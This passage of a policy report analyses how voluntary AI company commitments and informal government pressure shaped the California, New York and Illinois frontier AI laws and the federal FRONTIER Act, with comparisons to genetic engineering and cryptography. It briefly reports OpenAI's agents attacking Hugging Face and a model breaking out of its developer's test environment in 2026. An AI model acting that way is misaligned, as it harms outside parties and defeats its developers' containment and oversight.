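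| What loosened the controls | Lower estimates of risk | Foreign competition and free software, with some pressure from courts |

Leung compares genetic engineering, cryptography and aerospace by following each from early research to a mature industry. In all three, companies replaced the government as the main funders of research. The government came to depend more on commercial products and, as it saw greater security risks, tried harder to stop companies from spreading the technology abroad.

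Leung attributes some of the differences to who developed the technology first. Cryptography was "defence-first", because it had been developed in secret by the NSA, which treated outside research as a threat from the start. Biotechnology was "civilian-first", so the government initially cared more about economic growth and turned to security later. Congress tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens and on who could work with them in response to the anthrax letters of 2001, a quarter of a century after the NIH guidelines. She cautions that three cases are too few to test properly whether a technology's origins determine how much conflict follows.

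She classes AI as civilian-first. In 2019 she predicted that AI companies would come under more pressure to serve national defence, that the government would use export controls, that researchers would lose influence, and that legislation would increasingly constrain companies. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the export order of June 2026 and the small effect of employees' protests that year fit the first three predictions well. Her prediction about legislation has been less accurate at the federal level, where officials have constrained AI companies mostly without Congress.

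Neither case gives much support to the idea that informal influence helps bring about a national law requiring the same practice. Cambridge's ordinance comes closest, and it shows how easily a legislature can adopt rules that are already published. Congress could have adopted the same rules but did not. In cryptography, the NSA's conduct helped produce a statute that took power away from the agency.

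### How far each case is a guide to AI

The history of genetic engineering would be a good guide if the main dangers of AI had proved smaller than people feared, and if officials controlled something that nearly every developer needed. Neither condition clearly holds. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents casts doubt on the first. As for the second, the NIH could set conditions for most genetic engineering research because it funded the work, but AI developers raise most of their money privately.

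The 1974 pause in genetic engineering research is also a poor guide to what AI companies would lose by pausing. Most of the researchers worked in universities and had nothing to sell, so a scientist who stopped for some months might lose a discovery but no customers. Leading AI developers could lose large revenues to competitors, which helps explain why Anthropic withdrew its promise of a unilateral pause.

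Cryptography would be a good guide to AI regulation if customers could easily get equally good AI models from foreign or open-source developers. Export controls would then mostly hurt American companies, and officials would come under pressure to relax them. The comparison would also be stronger if courts treated limits on access to a model as limits on speech, as the judges did with Bernstein's program, but no court has ruled on this for AI.

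Cryptography is a poor guide to how easily AI can escape government control. An encryption algorithm fits in a journal article and runs on an ordinary computer, so the NSA could not withdraw DES once the government had published it. By contrast, Anthropic keeps the weights of its most capable models private, which is why the export order of June 2026 could make two of them unavailable everywhere.

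## Has informal influence helped or hindered AI legislation?

Congress never passed a law on genetic engineering research, and by December 2026 it had not passed one on frontier AI either, though California, New York and Illinois had. Their laws turn some of the companies' voluntary practices into legal duties and leave out others, including the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Legislators took much of their material from companies' safety policies, but it is harder to show that the companies' promises made these laws more or less likely to pass.

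### A short-lived federal duty

President Biden made part of the White House commitments compulsory about three months after the first companies signed them. Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of the model's weights, and their red-teaming results. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, so he didn't need a new statute.

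The order covered only three of the eight promises: testing models, protecting weights and sharing information with the government. It also required nothing more than reporting, so a company whose model did badly in red-teaming had to disclose the result but could still release the model.

A president can quickly turn a company's promise into a binding rule, but the next president can cancel that rule in a day. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The voluntary commitments lasted longer than the legal duty Biden had based on them.

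The threshold of 10²⁶ operations outlasted Biden's order. It defines a frontier model in California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York and Illinois laws, and the main federal bill. Later legislators may have copied the number from one another rather than from Biden, but his order was the first American measure to use it.

### How company policies became state law

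In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers write safety protocols, hire auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for recommendations. He signed a less strict successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor".

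SB 53 requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets risk thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards. Legislators were openly codifying a voluntary practice. In the law's opening findings, they wrote that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that this was not enough because "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

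New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original text banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

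The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, brought the law close to California's. They removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law uses much of the same text but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

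Later that month, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced a federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The table compares the companies' promises with the state laws and this bill.

| Voluntary practice | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | Copied, and made binding | Strengthened: licensed assessors judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate |
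| Hold back a model whose risks are too high (Seoul, 2024) | Dropped | Changed: the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model in an emergency |
| Attack models to find dangers (White House, 2023) | Weakened: companies publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but choose the tests | Strengthened for the largest developers, whose assessors report at least every six months |
| Report what models can and can't do (White House, 2023) | Copied in part: a report with each new model | Copied in part |
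| Protect model weights (White House, 2023) | Weakened: companies describe their security | Similar, but companies must report any theft |
| Share information about risks (White House, 2023) | Narrowed to reports to the state, with incident deadlines of 15 days or 72 hours | Narrowed to reports to officials, with a 72-hour deadline for incidents |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws (White House, 2023) | Dropped | Dropped |
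| Mark AI-generated content (White House, 2023) | Dropped, though California has a separate law on it | Dropped |
| Study social risks, and apply AI to social problems (White House, 2023) | Dropped | Dropped |

The laws required companies to have a framework but let them decide most of its content. Under SB 53, a company can even weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause training, and nothing in the law prohibited this.

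The most demanding promise in the Seoul text was to hold back a dangerous model. Companies made this promise voluntarily in 2024, but a promise they can withdraw restricts them much less than a ban that a state can enforce. Legislators in California and New York both passed a binding version, but neither took effect.

Protection of model weights weakened in a less obvious way. California requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result, a condition the FRONTIER Act does not have. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a model without the developer having to report it under California's rule.

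Some state laws impose duties that have no counterpart in the White House or Seoul promises. For example, California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, but New York does not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Legislation on audits came before the companies' voluntary promise, the reverse of the order for frameworks. An earlier California committee analysis describes a version of SB 53 that included annual audits from 2030, which legislators later removed. Illinois made audits compulsory in July 2026, and the six companies in the Joint Commitment promised to hire auditors that September. Illinois requires audited companies to publish the auditor's report, but the milder Joint Commitment does not. Economists would expect such a promise from companies trying to forestall a similar federal duty, though the companies may also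 have reasoned that they would need auditors anyway.

### Attempts to put promises in place of law

OpenAI twice asked officials to treat voluntary cooperation as a substitute for state law. In March 2025 it proposed that the federal government protect companies from state AI laws if they worked voluntarily with federal testers. In August, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom asking the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the EU's code of practice. OpenAI already had such an agreement and had said it would sign the code.

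OpenAI's offer to California is the clearest evidence for the claim that informal arrangements displace law, because the company explicitly proposed such an arrangement as a substitute for legal requirements. If California had agreed, OpenAI could have met the requirements of a statute through a testing arrangement that it was free to leave.

California accepted only a small part of the idea. Under SB 53, the state's emergency office can let companies report incidents under a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, provided the federal standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. Neither a private agreement with CAISI nor the EU's code would qualify. A company that chooses the federal option and then fails to follow it also breaks California law, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on companies that opt for it.

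Federal preemption would remove state laws more directly. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an order to fight state AI laws through lawsuits and the threat of withholding broadband money, Government Technology reported. New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act days later.

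Supporters of preemption argue that a developer sells the same model everywhere, so fifty sets of rules would multiply its paperwork and might contradict each other. This is a reasonable argument for one national standard, but a weaker one for removing state laws before Congress has passed a replacement. If the federal alternative consists of promises, preemption would leave companies with no binding rule on the risks those laws cover. When Trump announced the Joint Commitment in September 2026, he praised the industry's self-policing rather than asking Congress for a law, although the document left room for one.

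In early June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which combined federal duties with a three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft could have displaced all three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation. Opposition also came from the right, where Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports.

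The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act narrowed its limits on state law. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. King takes the clause to cover new state laws. But under the clause, states also may not "enforce" such obligations, so a court might have to decide whether the three existing laws remain in force.

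Attempts to replace AI laws with voluntary commitments have been open and persistent but mostly unsuccessful in the states. They may have had more effect in Congress, by giving members who were already reluctant to legislate a reason to wait. No member is on record as dropping an AI bill because of a voluntary commitment, the way Representative Cantwell dropped her encryption bill after Vice President Gore's letter in 1994.

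### Bills that responded to official pressure

Some members of Congress reacted to informal pressure by asking for rules. On 4 August 2026, as officials discussed their secret framework with AI companies, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats sent the administration a letter. Gioino (2026) reports in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that the senators cited the export order against Anthropic and the limits on GPT-5.6. They asked which standards officials used to judge a model, what legal authority officials had, which agencies decided, and what a company could do if it disagreed.

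In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argued that a new statute would achieve little if the administration could still use export law to shut down a model. They wanted Congress to hold orders issued under export law to the same standards as the rest of the regulatory regime.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act comes close to this. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with these steps and limits:

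1. The Secretary can issue a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lasts at most 45 days.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
3. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, though the Secretary can renew it on new findings. The Secretary must publish it, with redactions where necessary.
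4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

The Secretary would also have to send each order to Congress within three days. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any restriction imposed on those grounds without following the procedure. This would have helped Anthropic in June only if officials had cited such a risk. They cited military intelligence uses instead, and a future administration could do the same.

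Courts also could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary had issued a final one. The June order lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length would have ended before a court could decide whether it was justified. The bill would do even less to restrain a request like the one over GPT-5.6. Its exclusive procedure covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of restricting a model. That might include a request, but a company that has agreed to one is unlikely to sue.

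Only circumstantial evidence suggests that Section 8 was a reaction to June's events. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft eight days before the export order, so the order can't have prompted the bill as a whole. None of the six sponsors mentions the order or the GPT-5.6 episode in Obernolte's press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Still, the clause naming the president is hard to explain unless its drafters had some worry about how presidents use other powers.

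The link between informal influence and legislation is clearer for military AI. In March 2026, weeks after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons, and limit weapons that kill without human authorisation. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on two of these uses. Like the Computer Security Act of 1987, which reduced the NSA's role in civilian cryptography, Slotkin's bill would restrict the government rather than the companies it had pressured.

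### The bills in December 2026

| Measure | Status | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | First public summary of incidents due from 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, and amended in March 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
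| Great American AI Act | A discussion draft | The FRONTIER Act carries forward its rules on frontier models |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Not passed | Lapses in early January 2027 |
| AI Guardrails Act | Not passed | Lapses in early January 2027 |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and lists no further action by early September. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that isn't enacted before this Congress ends.

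Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and will control the committees from January. That helps bills on military AI, which had little chance while Republicans set the agenda. The effect on the FRONTIER Act is less clear, because Democrats might want stricter duties and less preemption of state laws, while many Republicans accept new duties mainly in return for preemption. Trump could veto any bill, and Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

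Trump's position is hard to predict. Beier and MacCarthy wrote in July that the administration seemed ready to support something like their proposal, but two months later Trump chose a voluntary agreement. He would find it awkward to reject a bill that turned the Joint Commitment into law, because he has already endorsed its contents. But such a bill might require little more than the companies have already promised.

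### What the companies ask for

By autumn 2026 several leading developers were calling for binding rules, but they wanted very different ones. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five companies.

| Company | Control over releases | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests models and can block a dangerous one | Independent assessors, with random assignment as one way to choose them |
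| OpenAI | CAISI becomes the central testing body, with no stated view on whether it could halt a release | Audits required in every state law |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to a body that the industry funds and the government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft (in 2023) | A regulator licenses powerful models | Testing as part of the licence |
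| Meta | No review before release, but officials get early access during training | None mentioned |

Only Anthropic's recent proposal and Microsoft's older one would clearly let officials stop a company from releasing a model. Google's plan would give legal backing to something close to self-regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead.

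OpenAI's position changed most. A year after Lehane asked California for an exemption, he was promoting what he called "reverse federalism", in which state laws lead up to a national standard. Beier and MacCarthy note that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois audit law. OpenAI may have changed its mind about audits, or it may have concluded that states would legislate anyway and that similar laws in every state would then cost it the least.

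The AI industry's election spending has been more mixed on regulation than the companies' statements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was an early backer of Leading the Future, a campaign fund that began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules.

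### Is this regulatory capture?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI policy, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for many new state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In Sacks's version, a leading company asks for strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them.

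*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a company that persuades legislators to pass a good law has not captured them.

Researchers held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way for companies to influence policy. A company sets the agenda when it gets officials to start from its own description of a problem or its own solution. Some interviewees pointed to Anthropic's safety policy and the White House commitments as examples. Experts mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13 interviews, and companies' control over information about their models in nine.

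Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, the danger Sacks described. One of them thought regulation added little to the barriers to entry in an industry where training a model could cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may also want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up.

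The study is limited because the researchers did not interview anyone then working for a company that develops such models, and because they held the interviews before any state had passed a frontier AI law. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy.

SB 53 fits the staffer's account better than it fits Sacks's charge. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so few start-ups have to comply. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents. Anthropic supported the bill, and the frameworks it requires resemble the policy Anthropic published in 2023. The law therefore required little change from Anthropic and may have required more from less careful rivals.

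That satisfies the second half of Wei and colleagues' definition, but not clearly the first. Requiring companies to publish a framework and follow it probably benefits the public, even if some companies find it convenient. The stronger evidence for capture is what legislators removed to satisfy opponents. The Assembly committee's list of changes includes dropping audits and protection for contractors who report dangers, and lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent technology companies, were among the groups still opposing the bill or asking for changes in September 2025. If capture occurred, it weakened the rules, as the interviewees had feared, rather than producing the strict rules that worried Sacks.

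### Other explanations for the record

Party control fits the broad pattern, since Democrats governed all three states that passed frontier laws and Republicans controlled Congress in 2025 and 2026. But it doesn't explain why a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later, which is better explained by the content of the two bills. It also doesn't explain why nearly every senator of both parties voted against preemption in 2025, or why Congress passed no frontier law in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats held the Senate and the White House.

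Industry lobbying explains why the laws are weak better than it explains how many passed. The cuts to SB 53 are direct evidence that lobbying weakened the laws, because the committee states that legislators made the cuts to meet opponents' concerns. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that federal lobbyists working on AI increased by 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. Yet the companies and their trade associations did not stop three large states from legislating. Lobbyists may have more success in Congress, where a bill has to pass more committees and win support from both parties.

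People on both sides of the debate have appealed to fear of China. Zuckerberg uses it to argue against delaying releases. Gillibrand and her colleagues used it to argue for clear rules, since customers who can't rely on American models might choose Chinese ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Gioino that price was the bigger reason companies chose Chinese models, though unpredictable policy made the problem worse. Competition with China is a serious argument against long reviews before release, but a poor explanation for the lack of a federal disclosure law, because publishing a safety framework hardly slows a company down.

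AI incidents came too late to explain the state laws. Illinois's governor signed the last of them before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack may have helped the FRONTIER Act, because Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor, cited a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. But the bill's June draft already contained its main duties. Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April, is a more plausible influence on the draft and the Illinois vote, though it was a warning about what models could do rather than an accident.

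The states also acted because Congress had not. Newsom's signing statement for SB 53 referred to "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois legislators then built on the California and New York laws to create a state-led national standard, and that the three states make up an estimated 40% of the American AI market. The states may have influenced Washington too. IAPP's *A view from DC* says it was probably no coincidence that the June draft appeared soon after the Illinois legislature voted and had the same central idea of outside audits.

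If federal promises and requests made Congress less likely to act, they may have left a gap that helped prompt state laws. Both rival claims would then be partly right, because informal influence would have hindered legislation in Congress and encouraged it in the states. But Congress might well have left the gap anyway, since it had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, even though there were no comparable White House commitments on privacy.

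### How much informal influence explains

Much of the content of the frontier laws came from informal influence. If no company had published a safety framework, legislators could not have written a law that mainly requires companies to publish one and follow it. Governments deserve only part of the credit, because three leading developers had published policies before the Seoul summit. But the deadline set at Seoul probably made it easier for California to call frameworks an industry best practice.

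Informal influence probably had little effect on whether states legislated at all. California's legislature passed SB 1047 when few companies had published frameworks. The frameworks may have mattered more to Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, with its strict duties, and then signed SB 53, which was based largely on what leading companies already did. If so, voluntary practice made the law easier to sign but also weaker. SB 53 might have been the strongest bill he would accept, or he might have accepted a stronger one if SB 53 had not been an option. His public statements don't show which is true, but his papers could.

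The federal government's testing of models has contributed much less to legislation. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* described the June order as the basis for a workable system of oversight that Trump had failed to make mandatory. Legislators have used little of it so far. They can't copy a classified test, and the FRONTIER Act goes back to counting computing operations. The June draft would have written CAISI into law and had it license the outside assessors. The July bill gives the licensing to a new under secretary of commerce and does not mention CAISI, although CAISI's officials have more experience of testing frontier models than almost anyone else in the government. Legislators have borrowed almost entirely from practices that companies published, rather than from those that companies and officials kept between themselves.
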